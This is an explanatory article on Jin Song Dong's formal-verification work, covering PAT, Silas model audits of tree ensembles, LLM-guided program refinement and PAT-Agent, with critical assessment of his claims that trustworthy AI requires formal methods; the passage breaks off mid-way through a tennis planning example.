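# Jin Song Dong on formal verification as a foundation for trustworthy AI

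## Who is Jin Song Dong, and what does he say AI needs before it can be trusted?

Jin Song Dong is a professor of computer science at the National University of Singapore (NUS). He works on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for describing a system precisely and proving things about its behaviour. Engineers in aerospace, defence and cybersecurity use them on systems that must not fail. In talks and in papers with many collaborators, Dong argues that people should rely on an AI system in high-stakes work only when formal reasoning can check its output, and that language models on their own do not meet that condition.

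### From specification languages to tennis

Dong earned his doctorate at the University of Queensland in 1995, worked for three years at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and joined the National University of Singapore (NUS) in 1998. His early research was on languages for writing down what a system must do. With Brendan Mahony he created Timed Communicating Object Z (TCOZ), which combines two older notations. Object-Z describes a system's data and the operations on it, and Timed CSP describes processes that run in parallel, exchange messages and keep to deadlines. An example of the kind of problem TCOZ was for is in a 1999 paper listed on his NUS homepage, which models how often the tasks on an aircraft's mission computer have to run.

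Once a description is that precise, a computer can check it. Dong's next large project was a program that does this, the Process Analysis Toolkit (PAT), which he built with his doctoral students Jun Sun and Yang Liu. PAT searches a model of a system for behaviour that the designer has ruled out. His later work includes Silas, a machine learning tool that he and six co-authors described in 2021 as a foundation for logical reasoning and verification. He has also used PAT to analyse tennis strategy before professional matches. He coaches tennis, all three of his children reached number one in national junior rankings, and he founded a conference series on sports analytics.

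Dong co-founded the commercial versions of both PAT and Silas, so he has a commercial interest in the approach he recommends. His National University of Singapore staff profile credits PAT with thousands of registered users in more than 150 countries and Silas with over 50,000 downloads. This interest is a reason to look harder at his broad claims about what AI requires, because those claims also describe the market for his products. It doesn't cast doubt on a particular proof, since anyone with the model and the tool can run the check again.

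### The basic ideas, with a lift

A formal specification states, in a logical language, what a system must or must not do. One rule for a lift might be that its doors are shut whenever it is moving. Formal verification means proving that the system, or a model of it, meets the specification. For the lift, that would mean proving that no sequence of button presses can make the controller break this rule.

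Model checking does this by automatically searching the states that the modelled system can reach. If a lift serves ten floors, its doors are either open or shut, and it is either moving or still, it has at most 40 states. A computer visits them all in an instant and either finds a route to a violation, which it prints step by step, or shows that there is none. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of lifts, so eight such lifts side by side have up to 40⁸ combined states, about 6.6 trillion.

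A theorem prover is software that helps build a proof and checks each step of it. An engineer could use one to show that the door rule holds for a lift with any number of floors, by proving it for two floors and then proving that adding a floor never breaks it. Theorem proving takes skilled labour, but it has worked on real systems, including the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4.

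An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values make a formula true, including formulas that contain arithmetic. For example, a lift might be designed not to move when its scale reads 600 kg or more, but the scale can read 5% low. The designer can use the solver to check whether any true weight w above 600 kg gives a reading, 0.95w, below 600 kg. The solver finds one, such as 620 kg, which reveals a bug: the lift could move while overloaded.

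A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text that generates text or code by predicting what comes next. It can write a lift controller in seconds, but it can also hallucinate, which means producing plausible output that is false or does not follow logically. For example, the controller's code might look correct but open the doors while the lift is moving.

### What he has said, and when

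Until 2017 Dong's invited talks were mostly about modelling languages, model checking and what he called event analytics. In June 2018 he gave a keynote called "Decision Making via Model Checking". In 2014 he and four co-authors had already published a way to plan by model checking. In general, this technique involves giving the model checker the claim that a goal cannot be reached. Any counterexample it finds is a plan for reaching the goal.

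He first used the word "trusted" in a talk title in May 2019, with "Trusted Decision Making and Dependable Intelligence" at an AI exhibition in Suzhou. He used a shortened version of that title in 2020 and the full one again in Paris in June 2022. His talk in Bengaluru in January 2024 was titled "Trusted AI and Reasoning beyond ChatGPT", and his talk in Dali that December was titled "Dependable Intelligence and Reasoning Beyond LLM". The titles show when his subject moved from decisions in general to language models, but his homepage lists only each talk's title, place and date, which is too little to reconstruct what he argued.

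HKUST's announcement of Dong's August 2025 talk in Hong Kong, *Trusted AI and Reasoning Beyond LLM* (2025), includes a full abstract. In it, Dong objects that nothing guarantees that the code language models write is correct. He proposes to guide and check that code with program refinement (turning a specification into a program by steps that each preserve correctness), and to pair models with formal tools in system design. He also says that language models are weak at planning and strategy, and that formal reasoning is needed there.

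Dong gave a later version of the talk at the University of Hong Kong. The announcement is undated but cites papers from 2026 conferences. The talk covers the same three subjects in the same order, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 replace OpenAI's o3 among the examples, and the planning problems on which models fall short are now described as "complex". Dong also adds a closing vision of human life after artificial general intelligence, which he calls the "Player Era".

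The opening complaint hardly changed between the two abstracts, though the models had improved a good deal. This is consistent up to a point, because a better model can make fewer errors and still offer no guarantee. But the complaint about planning concerns ability, and such claims go out of date as models improve. The word "complex" may be a small concession to this.

### The 2025 argument

The fullest statement of the view is a position paper, meaning one that argues for a view instead of reporting a result, at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, maintain that trustworthy AI agents require the integration of language models and formal methods. Dong is the last of the twelve authors. Laid out as premises and conclusion, their case is roughly this:

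1. In high-stakes work such as law and healthcare, people need assurance that an output is correct.
2. Language models cannot give that assurance, because training makes them produce likely text, and likely text can be false.
3. Formal methods can give it, but they are hard to learn, scale badly and adapt poorly to everyday uses whose requirements keep changing.
4. Each can supply what the other lacks.
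5. Therefore trustworthy AI agents need the two together.

In the lay summary of *Position*, the group stresses that language models and formal tools have to help each other. The anonymous draft they submitted to the conference has an example of each direction. Sledgehammer, a tool that looks for proofs automatically, must first pick about 1,000 promising lemmas out of tens of thousands. Dong and co-authors suggest that a language model could improve the choice by writing a plain description of what each lemma is for. In the other direction, they had GPT-4o write a model of a car's locking system. The model allowed the key to be locked inside the car, and a model checker called PAT found the sequence of events that led there. They expect the same design to work with other tools such as PRISM and UPPAAL.

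The abstract's wording changed slightly between submission and publication. Zhang and colleagues dropped creativity from their list of language models' strengths and replaced "efficiency" with limited scalability as an obstacle for formal methods. They claim in both versions that integration is "necessary".

### Is hallucination inevitable?

To support the second premise, Dong and co-authors write in the draft of *Position* that hallucination is mathematically proven to be inevitable, citing a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues. This is a weaker point against language models than it sounds.

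Xu and colleagues treat a language model and the truth as computable functions from questions to answers, and count any mismatch between them as a hallucination. The core of their proof is a diagonal argument. They list the possible models, then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer on the first question, from the second model's answer on the second question, and so on down the list, so every model is wrong about something. No model can match every possible truth, so a model used to answer every question must sometimes hallucinate.

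The theorem doesn't establish how often models make errors. It is compatible with an error on one question in ten or one in a trillion. The errors also need not fall on questions that anybody would ask, because the proof uses a "truth" constructed to make the models fail. A hospital deciding whether to use a model for drug doses can't learn from the theorem how often the doses would be wrong.

The reasoning covers any program that always gives an answer, so it also applies to a language model connected to a theorem prover if the combined system has to answer everything. A formal checker avoids this problem because it can report that it found no proof. It is useful because it is sound, meaning that whatever it certifies is true of the model it was given, even if it fails to certify some true things. That model may still not fit the world. Dong and co-authors would do better to base the second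 premise on soundness, which language models lack, than on inevitability.

### The four alternatives

The draft also has replies to people who would make do with one method.

Dong and co-authors object to relying on a model's reasoning in ordinary language, as some would, because nothing checks the steps it writes out before answering. The reasoning can read well and still contain a step that does not follow, though they grant that statistical reasoning can be more efficient than strict formalism in some domains. They are right that unchecked steps provide no guarantee, but how much this matters in practice depends on how often the steps are wrong, which has to be measured.

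Expert systems, the hand-written rule bases of earlier AI, have the opposite fault. They usually make the closed-world assumption that anything not stated as true is false. If a patient's file does not mention a penicillin allergy, the system concludes that there is none. Dong and co-authors recommend formal constraints and open-world techniques, which treat a missing fact as unknown. Dong had relevant experience, having spent part of the 2000s checking ontologies for the Semantic Web, whose languages take the open-world view. This is a sound argument against old expert systems, but it does less to distinguish them from formal methods, because people also have to write specifications by hand and can leave them incomplete.

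Dong and co-authors object to using language models alone because the models hallucinate, provide no traceable route from evidence to answer, and can answer the same question differently on different days. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents for the model to use, helps with facts but does not ensure that the model reasons correctly from them. A model can have the right contract and still apply an exception to the wrong clause. Dong and co-authors add that fine-tuning cannot easily supply deep reasoning. That claim, written in early 2025, now looks weak because later training has produced much stronger reasoners. The points about traceability and guarantees do not depend on that claim.

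Finally, the twelve authors acknowledge that formal methods are not enough alone. Exhaustive search becomes impractical on large systems, as the example of the eight lifts suggests. Specifications and proofs take a great deal of expert labour, and some aspects of a system cannot be formalised at all, particularly in unpredictable surroundings. They propose that language models suggest proofs and constraints, which the formal tools then accept or reject. This is a good division of labour, since a wrong suggestion wastes time but cannot get past a sound checker. It does not solve the third problem, though, because a language model cannot make a requirement provable if nobody can state it formally.

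### Necessary, or only useful?

The replies amount to an argument by elimination that, since none of the four single methods is enough, two of them must be combined. But this doesn't show that the combination is necessary, because there are other options. One could pair a language model with extensive testing, human review, a second model that looks for mistakes, or statistical bounds on its error rate. Some of these may be poor, but the replies don't rule them out.

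The argument also depends on what "trustworthy" means. If it means "comes with a proof", then language models need formal methods more or less by definition, because formal methods supply proofs. But if it means "fails rarely enough for the job", which is how people usually decide whether to trust a surgeon or a bridge, then the answer depends on error rates and costs. The draft relies on case studies and conceptual exploration, which can show that a combination works but not that nothing else would. For example, a few well-chosen tests might also have caught the car key problem.

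The claim that formal methods need language models to be trustworthy is even harder to defend. CompCert, seL4 and PAT all earned their reputations without language models. Formal methods need help from language models to reach more users at lower cost, which is a good reason to combine the two but concerns adoption rather than trust.

A narrower claim holds for requirements that something must never happen, when they can be written down precisely and a single failure is intolerable. Testing is not enough for these requirements, because no set of trials covers 6.6 trillion states. They need a proof or something equivalent, and if a language model wrote the system, integration in the sense of *Position* is close to unavoidable. For the rest of what AI agents do, Dong and co-authors have shown that integration is useful.

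Dong is also first author of a later paper on the subject, "Synergizing LLMs and Formal Methods for Neural-Symbolic Reasoning". *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, accepted it in April 2026, according to the publication list of his former student Jing Sun at the University of Auckland. Six of its seven authors also co-wrote the ICML paper, whose 2025 draft already stated the goal of "neural-symbolic" AI, which joins neural networks to logical reasoning. The new title uses "synergizing" where the old one used "require". The change could mean that the new paper calls the combination useful rather than necessary, or it could be only a choice of words. The listing has no abstract, and the title alone isn't enough to tell which.

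## How can a learned model explain its decisions and be proved to obey a rule?

Before they turned to language models, Dong and his collaborators worked on classifiers, a simpler kind of AI that learns from past cases how to sort new ones. A bank might use one to sort loan applications into good and bad risks. *Towards Dependable and Explainable Machine Learning Using Automated Reasoning* (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2018) proposed using SMT solvers to explain and check such models. The Dong in that citation is the second author, Jie Dong of Dependable Intelligence, the company behind the tool Silas. Jin Song Dong is the third author. *Silas* (Bride, Hóu and colleagues, 2019) then described the full tool.

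Dong and co-authors want machine learning to be a "white box" with three properties. Users should be able to see how a model works and ask why it made a particular prediction (explainability), and to prove that it obeys a rule they have written (verifiability). Engineers should be able to steer the training so that the model obeys the rule (interactability). The authors want this partly because the law in some countries requires lenders to give a reason for refusing a loan.

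Dong and co-authors chose to work with decision trees. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of tests, and each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the class. An ensemble combines the scores of many trees and is usually more accurate than one tree. They decided against linear models, which they considered easy to explain but often less accurate, and neural networks, which they considered accurate but too intricate for formal logic. They also note that tree ensembles sometimes predict better than deep learning on tabular data.

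This makes a model easy for a solver to process, but not easy for a person to read. Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed random forests, a common type of tree ensemble, graded them A+ for prediction and F for interpretability, according to *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025). One Silas model that predicts flight delays has 100 trees with more than 32,000 branches each.

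### From branches to reasons

Suppose a decision tree refuses anyone who earns under £30,000 and approves the rest unless they missed a payment last year. The approval branch becomes a conjunction that implies the class "approve": income is at least £30,000 *and* no payment was missed. Two branches end in refusal, so the full condition for refusal is a disjunction: income is under £30,000, *or* income is at least £30,000 and a payment was missed.

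In an ensemble, the conditions that lead to one class often contradict each other. Suppose some trees diagnose diabetes using "age at least 30" (weight 3), "glucose at least 155" (weight 2) and "age under 25" (weight 1), where a heavier weight marks a condition that separated the classes better in training. No patient meets all three. A solver can find the maximum satisfiable subset, which is the compatible set with the greatest total weight, here the first two conditions. Bride and colleagues treat this subset as the "core reasons" for the class. The two age conditions form a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of conditions that cannot all hold but could if any one were dropped. The core locates a conflict, and the group suggests trimming the tree there or training extra small trees to deal with the disagreement.

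They tried the method on a random forest and a dataset of 768 patients. Ages 30 to 34 and one or two pregnancies were among the key indicators of diabetes, while ages 21 to 22 and no pregnancies strongly indicated its absence. Insulin level was not a strong indicator of either. They warn that 768 patients may not represent a larger population.

A core reason is a region where the branches agree most, and the model may give the same answer well outside it. In the 2019 paper, the core glucose range for diabetes is 155 to 157, but a reading of 180 is not evidence that a patient does not have diabetes. These ranges also do not identify causes. Bride and colleagues report that age contributes 26.55% of a model's decision-making, but this figure describes only the forest, and a forest that had learned a coincidental pattern could produce the same figure.

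Dong and several of the same co-authors later found a bigger problem. To get explanations broad enough to be useful, Silas samples from the trees and their conditions. Zhang, Hóu and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning*, admit that different sampling settings can produce vastly different explanations, and that the default settings often give simple ones that diverge from the model. Their replacement searches automatically for settings that balance brevity against agreement with the model. On the diabetes data it reduced a forest of 11,106 rules to six:

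| Points towards diabetes | Weight | Points away from diabetes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index over 28.7 | 30 | Family-history score up to 0.7 | 30 |
| Age over 27.5 | 22 | Glucose up to 130 | 23 |
| Glucose over 122.5 | 20 | Glucose up to 157.5 | 21 |

The six rules give a 40-year-old with a body mass index of 32, glucose of 140 and a family-history score of 0.5 72 points for diabetes and 51 against, so they predict diabetes. The rules are easy to follow and were as accurate as the forest, at 80%. But they agreed with it on only 92 of the 100 test patients, so they don't explain the forest's decisions for the other eight.

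### Reasons that come with a guarantee

Other researchers have worked on explanations that cannot contradict the model. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of a case's feature values that guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take.

Silas explains a single prediction by joining all the branches that the case followed. This guarantees the prediction but isn't minimal, and even one small tree has the same problem. For example, a tree might approve all homeowners, and otherwise approve anyone with a steady job. A tenant with a job follows the branch "not a homeowner, and has a steady job". The job alone was enough, but the branch makes it look as if renting helped. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved that a branch can be arbitrarily longer than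 the real reason. They found redundant conditions almost everywhere they looked, including in textbook examples, and gave fast algorithms for removing them.

Those algorithms are for single trees. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved that for ensembles, even checking whether a given set of values is sufficient is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Using smaller trees does not remove the difficulty, but using only a few trees does.

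Finding an explanation can be easier in practice than in the worst case. Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, tested two tools on 20 datasets, using forests of 100 trees, each at most six questions deep. Within 100 seconds per case, PyXAI, an existing tool, found a sufficient explanation every time, and their own tool did so 57.7% of the time. But a tree of depth six has at most 64 leaves, so these results are weak evidence about models the size of Silas's flight forest.

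### Proving that a model obeys a rule

Silas's Model Audit is for the second demand, verifiability. The user writes two conditions, one for each class. A model obeys the specification if, for every possible input:

- whenever the model predicts "positive", the positive condition is true of that input;
- whenever the model predicts "negative", the negative condition is true of that input.

Bride and colleagues illustrate this with Kick, a public dataset on whether used cars at auction are good buys. They imagine that a manufacturer has recalled one model from one year. The positive condition is then that the car has not been recalled, and negative predictions need no restriction.

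The audit checks one tree at a time, using the SMT solver Z3 to search for an input on which that tree breaks the rule. The model passes if no tree has such an input. The paper mistakenly joins a tree's "if... then" branch rules with "or". Because an input follows only one branch and trivially satisfies the rules for the others, the combined formula would always be true, and no model could pass on any rule worth checking. The branch rules should be joined with "and", which the software presumably does, since some of the models in the experiments passed.

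Why is it enough to check the trees separately? The proof is short:

1. Suppose the ensemble predicts "positive" for some input. Its score is a weighted average of the trees' scores, so the average score for "positive" is above one half.
2. An average cannot be above one half unless at least one tree's score is. So at least one tree predicts "positive" for this input.
3. That tree passed the audit, so the positive condition is true of the input.
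4. The same reasoning works for "negative".

(Exact ties cause no trouble if the trees and the ensemble break them in the same way.)

Dong and co-authors note that the theorem fails with more than two classes. For example, one tree might score A at 60% and C at 40%, while another scores B at 60% and C at 40%. C then has the highest average score although neither tree predicted it, so C's condition has not been checked. If each tree cast one whole vote, the theorem would hold for any number of classes, because the winning class would need a vote from at least one tree.

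Even with two classes, an ensemble can obey a rule that one of its trees breaks. Suppose a bank uses three trees, and its rule is never to approve anyone who earns under £20,000. For these applicants, two of the trees never score approval above 20%, but the third gives 90% to those with a long credit history. The average is at most about 43%, so the ensemble refuses them all and obeys the rule, but the audit fails because of the third tree. A failed audit therefore means only that the rule is unproved. Dong and his co-authors accept this in exchange for speed, but it could be a serious handicap in a forest of 1,000 trees, where one such tree is enough to block the proof.

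Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, bound an ensemble's output by adding up the highest score each tree can give. If the bank did this using only the leaves that an applicant under £20,000 can reach, it would get the 43% above, which proves the rule. This adaptation would still look at each leaf only once, but it would pass every model that Model Audit passes and some that it doesn't.

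### What the shortcut saves

The exact alternative is to consider every combination of leaves, one from each tree. A small loan example in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) uses three trees with three, four and two leaves, which makes nine leaves in total and 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations. In general, B trees of depth d have at most B·2^d leaves and up to 2^(dB) combinations. For 25 trees of depth 20, the maximums are 26,214,400 leaves and 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150, combinations.

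The first figure makes the exact method look worse than it is, because many combinations are impossible and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani discard these early. For instance, one tree may require a number to be below zero while another requires it to be above five. They checked a forest of this size in 42 minutes, though only for small disturbances around each test case, and a similar forest trained on noisier data took almost 15 hours. Model Audit took under 20 minutes on 1,000 trees with a depth of up to 32. The tasks differ too much to compare these times directly, but Model Audit clearly scales better.

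Exact checks are now quick for small models. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) used Z3 to check a whole ensemble of 100 trees of depth five. The model uses four measurements at each site to predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways, and its test accuracy was 82.5%. It broke all four of Kumar's safety rules, and Z3 found each violation within a second. One rule was that the model should not predict sliding where groundwater is more than 5 metres down, but it predicted sliding with 91% confidence at a site with groundwater at 5.65 metres. SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features, ranked groundwater last of the four, so an engineer reading its explanation would have seen nothing wrong. Silas's feature scores are partly inspired by SHAP, which is a good reason not to rely on Silas's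 explanations in place of its audit.

Kumar's results also support checking one tree at a time when the rule allows it. If stronger shaking never lowers any single tree's risk score, it cannot lower the total. For a model trained to obey this rule, proving it tree by tree took 0.6 seconds, compared with 480 seconds for the whole ensemble at once.

### Building the rule in

If a model fails the audit, Silas can use Enforcement Learning to train another that is certain to pass. This method first deletes the training cases that contradict the specification, then puts the user's two conditions at the top of every tree. An input that fails the positive condition goes straight to a "negative" leaf, one that fails the negative condition goes to a "positive" leaf, and only the rest reach the part of the tree learned from data. Every tree then obeys the rule, so by the theorem the ensemble does too.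 The user must ensure that no input fails both conditions, because either answer would then break the specification.

This method is sound but modest. Every tree starts with the same tests, so the forest need not have learned anything about recalled cars, and a simple filter in front of it would provide the same guarantee.

However, a filter can offer a better tradeoff than changing what the model learns. Kumar tried to enforce the earthquake rules by restricting the direction of each measurement's effect during training. None of the 33 variants was both over 80% accurate and fully compliant, and the most compliant was 67.2% accurate and still broke the groundwater rule. Three of the four rules forbid one answer in some region, which Silas's guard is designed to enforce. One of those regions had only four training sites, none of which slid, so overriding the model there should barely reduce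 measured accuracy. Kumar didn't test such a guard. It could not enforce the rule about stronger shaking, because that rule compares two inputs and a Silas specification applies to one input at a time.

Silas is fast even with these features. Bride and colleagues report that it took 196 seconds on ten million flight records, while two established tools, H2O and Ranger, each took about 1,200. It used 4.3 GB of memory, compared with 12.6 GB for H2O and 30 GB for Ranger. It also ranked delayed flights above punctual ones slightly more reliably, scoring 0.793 against 0.772 and 0.741, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. H2O did slightly better under some settings on two other datasets. These are the developers' own tests from 2019.

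The harder limit is on which rules users can check. The proofs cover two-class predictions from tables, and someone has to think of each rule and state it in terms of the table's columns. "Never approve an income under £20,000" is easy to write, but "Do not discriminate by ethnicity" is not if the table has a column for postcode and none for ethnicity. Z3 cannot determine which uses of a postcode count as discrimination, so the bank would have to decide that first.

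## How does he propose to check a language model's code, designs and plans?

Silas can audit a forest because it can check each small decision tree separately. A language model has no such parts, and its answer can be a whole program. In his recent Hong Kong talks, Dong therefore left the model itself unverified and applied formal tools to the code, designs and plans it is asked to produce.

### Code

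Dong and his co-authors have a language model build a program in small steps and use a prover to check each one, whereas programmers usually ask for a finished program and then test it. The steps follow the rules of the refinement calculus. In his HKUST abstract, Dong calls this method a "formal chain of thought".

*Automated program refinement* (Cai, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presented the method, with a tool named Refine4LLM, at POPL, a leading conference on programming languages. *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement* (Cai, Hou and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier version, LLM4PR.

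A specification in this calculus has the form x : [pre, post], where x stands for the variables that the program may change, the precondition "pre" describes the states in which it may start, and the postcondition "post" describes the states in which it must finish. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines refinement through the weakest precondition wp(S, P), the broadest starting condition from which S is sure to terminate with P true. S₁ refines S₀, written S₀ ⊑ S₁, if wp(S₀, P) implies wp(S₁, P) for every P. S₁ can then replace S₀ anywhere and still meet every guarantee that S₀ met. Refinements can be chained, so if every step is sound, the final program satisfies the original specification.

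Four of the rules are enough for a small example:

- **Assignment:** x : [pre, post] ⊑ x = E, if "pre" implies "post" with E written in place of x.
- **Sequence:** x : [pre, post] ⊑ x : [pre, mid]; x : [mid, post].
- **Choice:** x : [pre, post] ⊑ if G then x : [pre ∧ G, post] else x : [pre ∧ ¬G, post].
- **Loop:** x : [I, I ∧ ¬G] ⊑ while G do x : [I ∧ G, I ∧ 0 ≤ V < V₀].

In the loop rule, I is the invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and after every round. V is the variant, a whole number that falls in every round but never below zero (V₀ is its value when the round starts). V cannot fall forever, so the loop ends. At that point the guard G is false and I is still true.

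Cai and colleagues use square roots as their example. GPT-4 and GitHub's Copilot both wrote programs that search for the root of N between 0 and N. This fails for N = 0.25, whose root, 0.5, is larger than N. The specification asks for two numbers, at most e apart, with the root between them:

x, y : [N ≥ 0 ∧ e > 0, x² ≤ N < y² ∧ y ≤ x + e]

LLM4PR derives a program like this:

1. The language model chooses the sequence rule, with x² ≤ N < y² as the halfway point. The program will first find any pair of numbers around the root, then bring them closer together.
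2. For the first part the model proposes x = 0 and y = N + 1. The assignment rule requires that N ≥ 0 and e > 0 imply 0 ≤ N < (N + 1)². This condition goes to a prover, which confirms it.
3. For the second part the model chooses a loop with the guard y > x + e and the invariant x² ≤ N < y². When the guard fails, y ≤ x + e, as the specification demands.
4. Inside the loop the model takes the midpoint m = (x + y)/2. If m² > N it sets y to m, and otherwise it sets x to m. The prover checks that the invariant survives in both cases.

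The program must also stop. The basic rule requires the variant V to be a whole number, which rules out using the gap between x and y, so V can instead be the number of times the gap must still be halved. For N = 2 and e = 0.01, the gap starts at 3 and halves in each round, and the loop runs nine times. Cai and colleagues instead adapt the rule to decimals and add a runtime check that the variant has changed. They had reason to add it, since one of GPT-4's attempts ran forever on the square root of 5 because rounding stopped its estimate from changing.

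If the model had proposed y = N in step 2, as GPT-4 and Copilot in effect did, the condition would be 0 ≤ N < N², which is false for N = 0.25. The prover would fail to prove it, so the tool would return the error to the model, with a counterexample if one is available, and the model would try again. After several failures, the tool goes back one step and has the model choose a different rule. The prover can also fail on a true condition that is hard to prove, and the tool then discards a good step.

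According to the tool's own page, *Refine4LLM*, the theorem prover Coq does the proving with help from four automatic provers, including Z3. The user ends up with a program and a proof that it meets the specification on every permitted input. The one exception is a program with a loop that nobody has proved will end. The group still accepts such a program as "partially correct", meaning that any answer it gives is right but it may never give one.

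The guarantee also depends on the rules being correct. In the 2024 paper, Cai and colleagues add a more flexible sequence rule and write one of its conditions backwards. The last step's new goal should imply the original goal, but their version requires only that the original goal imply the new one. Taken literally, this would allow the goal of sorting a list to be replaced with "true", which a program that does nothing satisfies. Their summary of what the tool does has the ordinary sequence rule, so this is probably a mistake in the write-up. But it is a good reason to prove the rules correct in Coq, as other researchers have done for versions of the calculus.

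### How much the proofs add

Cai and colleagues tested LLM4PR on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and on EvalPlus, which has the same problems with over 80 times as many tests. They could write formal specifications for 157 of the 164 problems.

| System | Input | Problems | Passed HumanEval | Passed EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | English | 164 | 125 | 116 |
| GPT-3.5 | English | 164 | 126 | 116 |
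| Claude 3 | English | 164 | 136 | 126 |
| GPT-4 | English | 164 | 145 | 128 |
| GPT-4 | English and specification | 157 | 148 | 142 |
| LLM4PR | Specification | 157 | 150 | 150 |

On the harder tests, GPT-4 passed 78% from English alone, 90% with the specification and 96% as part of LLM4PR. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from giving GPT-4 a precise statement of the problem, without any proof. The proofs mattered more to whether programs still passed when the tests became harder. Six fewer programs passed when GPT-4 had only the specifications, while LLM4PR lost none, as one would expect of verified code.

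The specifications required human work. GPT-4 translated 115 of the 157 correctly, and people checked them all. Cai and colleagues reply that this work is unavoidable, since code can only be correct relative to a specification. That is fair, but the comparison with models working from plain English still partly measures human help. The test also used short functions and older models. According to the 2025 paper's abstract, Refine4LLM produces more robust code than its competitors, takes less time over refinement and verification, and can now learn further refinement rules, but the abstract gives no figures.

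*Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026), which cites the POPL paper, applies the idea to generating descriptions of hardware circuits.

### Designs

A system design describes several things that act at once, such as a driver, a key, a door and an engine. Here the language model writes a formal model of the system, and PAT checks it.

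In the car-key example, Zhang and colleagues blame this line of GPT-4o's model:

`[key == i && owner[i] == near] leavekey {key = incar;}`

The square brackets hold a guard, the condition under which the action can happen, and the curly brackets hold the action's effect. Here, person i can leave the key in the car if they have it and are standing near the car. The guard doesn't include the door, so they can do this even when the car is locked.

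This happens most simply when the owner locks the car from outside and then "leaves" the key in it. After PAT returned its counterexample, GPT-4o added the condition `door == open` to the guard. It also allowed a person to lock the door only when standing near the car with the key in hand, or when sitting inside. Without the second change, the owner could drop the key in through the open door and then lock the door. The revised model passed. Someone inside can apparently still lock the door with the key in the car, so the rule that PAT checked presumably concerns a car with nobody in it.

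Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PAT-Agent*, turned this into an automatic loop:

1. **Planning.** OpenAI's o3-mini reads the description, lists the variables and the possible actions with their guards, and writes a detailed plan in English.
2. **Translation.** Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet turns the plan into PAT's language, with the help of a short syntax guide and a similar worked example.
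3. **Checking.** The user has stated some properties and whether each should be true of the system. PAT compares the model with these expectations.
4. **Repair.** If one fails, the software picks out the likeliest culprits from PAT's sequence of actions, favouring those that come late or recur. It then tells Claude to tighten a guard if something bad can happen, or to loosen one if something good cannot. It allows five rounds.

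The first two steps are an example of autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal specification or proof. In the paper's car example, PAT found that the driver could start the engine and get out, and the car could then drive off empty. The natural fix is to require a driver in the car before it moves. If the model also lets drivers climb out of a moving car, the same property fails again, and that must be fixed in the next round.

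Zuo and colleagues tried PAT-Agent on 40 systems with 133 properties between them. They took 26 systems from PAT's own library, eight from a collection of exercises for another tool, Alloy, and six from a textbook. PAT-Agent satisfied every property of all 40, with a median time of 4.34 minutes per system. Language models that wrote the PAT code directly, with the same guide and examples, managed this for between 37.5% and 52.5% of systems. Removing parts of the loop gave these results:

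| Version | Models that compiled | Systems with every property satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Full PAT-Agent | 100% | 100% |
| No repair | 100% | 75% |
| No planning | 75% | 60% |
| Neither | 75% | 47.5% |

Planning and repair evidently serve different purposes. Without a plan, a quarter of the models didn't compile, and repair never fixed them. With a plan, all 40 models compiled. Thirty were correct on the first attempt, and repair fixed the other ten, some only after the second round.

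The 100% score is limited evidence of success because the loop keeps going until the model satisfies the user's properties, and the score counts how many of those same properties it satisfies. Each system has only about three properties, so a model could satisfy them all and still contain other errors. The language models working directly also had only one attempt. A fairer comparison is between the two one-attempt versions that used Claude to write the code, which scored 75% with a plan and 47.5% without. The result also depends on which language models are paired. The five other pairings the group tried scored between 67.5% and 85%.

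A small user study is better evidence, because Zuo and colleagues scored the results against reference properties. They gave 20 people with a background in computer science, most of them new to PAT, four systems to model. Half used PAT-Agent, and the others could use any other tool, including language models. The PAT-Agent group's models gave the right result on 96.9% of the reference properties and took 12.85 minutes on average, compared with 66.3% and 17.11 minutes for the other group. However, the PAT-Agent group got an extra demonstration, and one of the four systems was the car from the paper.

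PAT guarantees that no reachable state or sequence of steps in the finished model breaks the stated properties, so it does not catch mistakes in the properties themselves. Zuo and colleagues hoped to extend the method to other formal languages, including Event-B, and Dong is last author on a 2026 paper about an Event-B agent.

### Plans

One of the four systems in the user study was the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are missionaries. The people and boat can be arranged in at most 32 ways, so planning by model checking, as in Dong's 2014 work, is easy, and the language model only has to describe the puzzle correctly.

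For strategy in games and sports, Dong's alternative to language models is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a choice of actions in each, and a probability for every state that an action can lead to. The solver works out V(s), the best achievable chance of winning from state s:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The action that gives the maximum is the best move.

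Here is a small tennis example with invented figures. A player has two serves. The hard one lands in 60% of the time and then wins 75% of points, and the safe one lands in 95% of the time and then wins 55%. There are two states to decide in, first serve and second serve, and it is easiest to start with the second:

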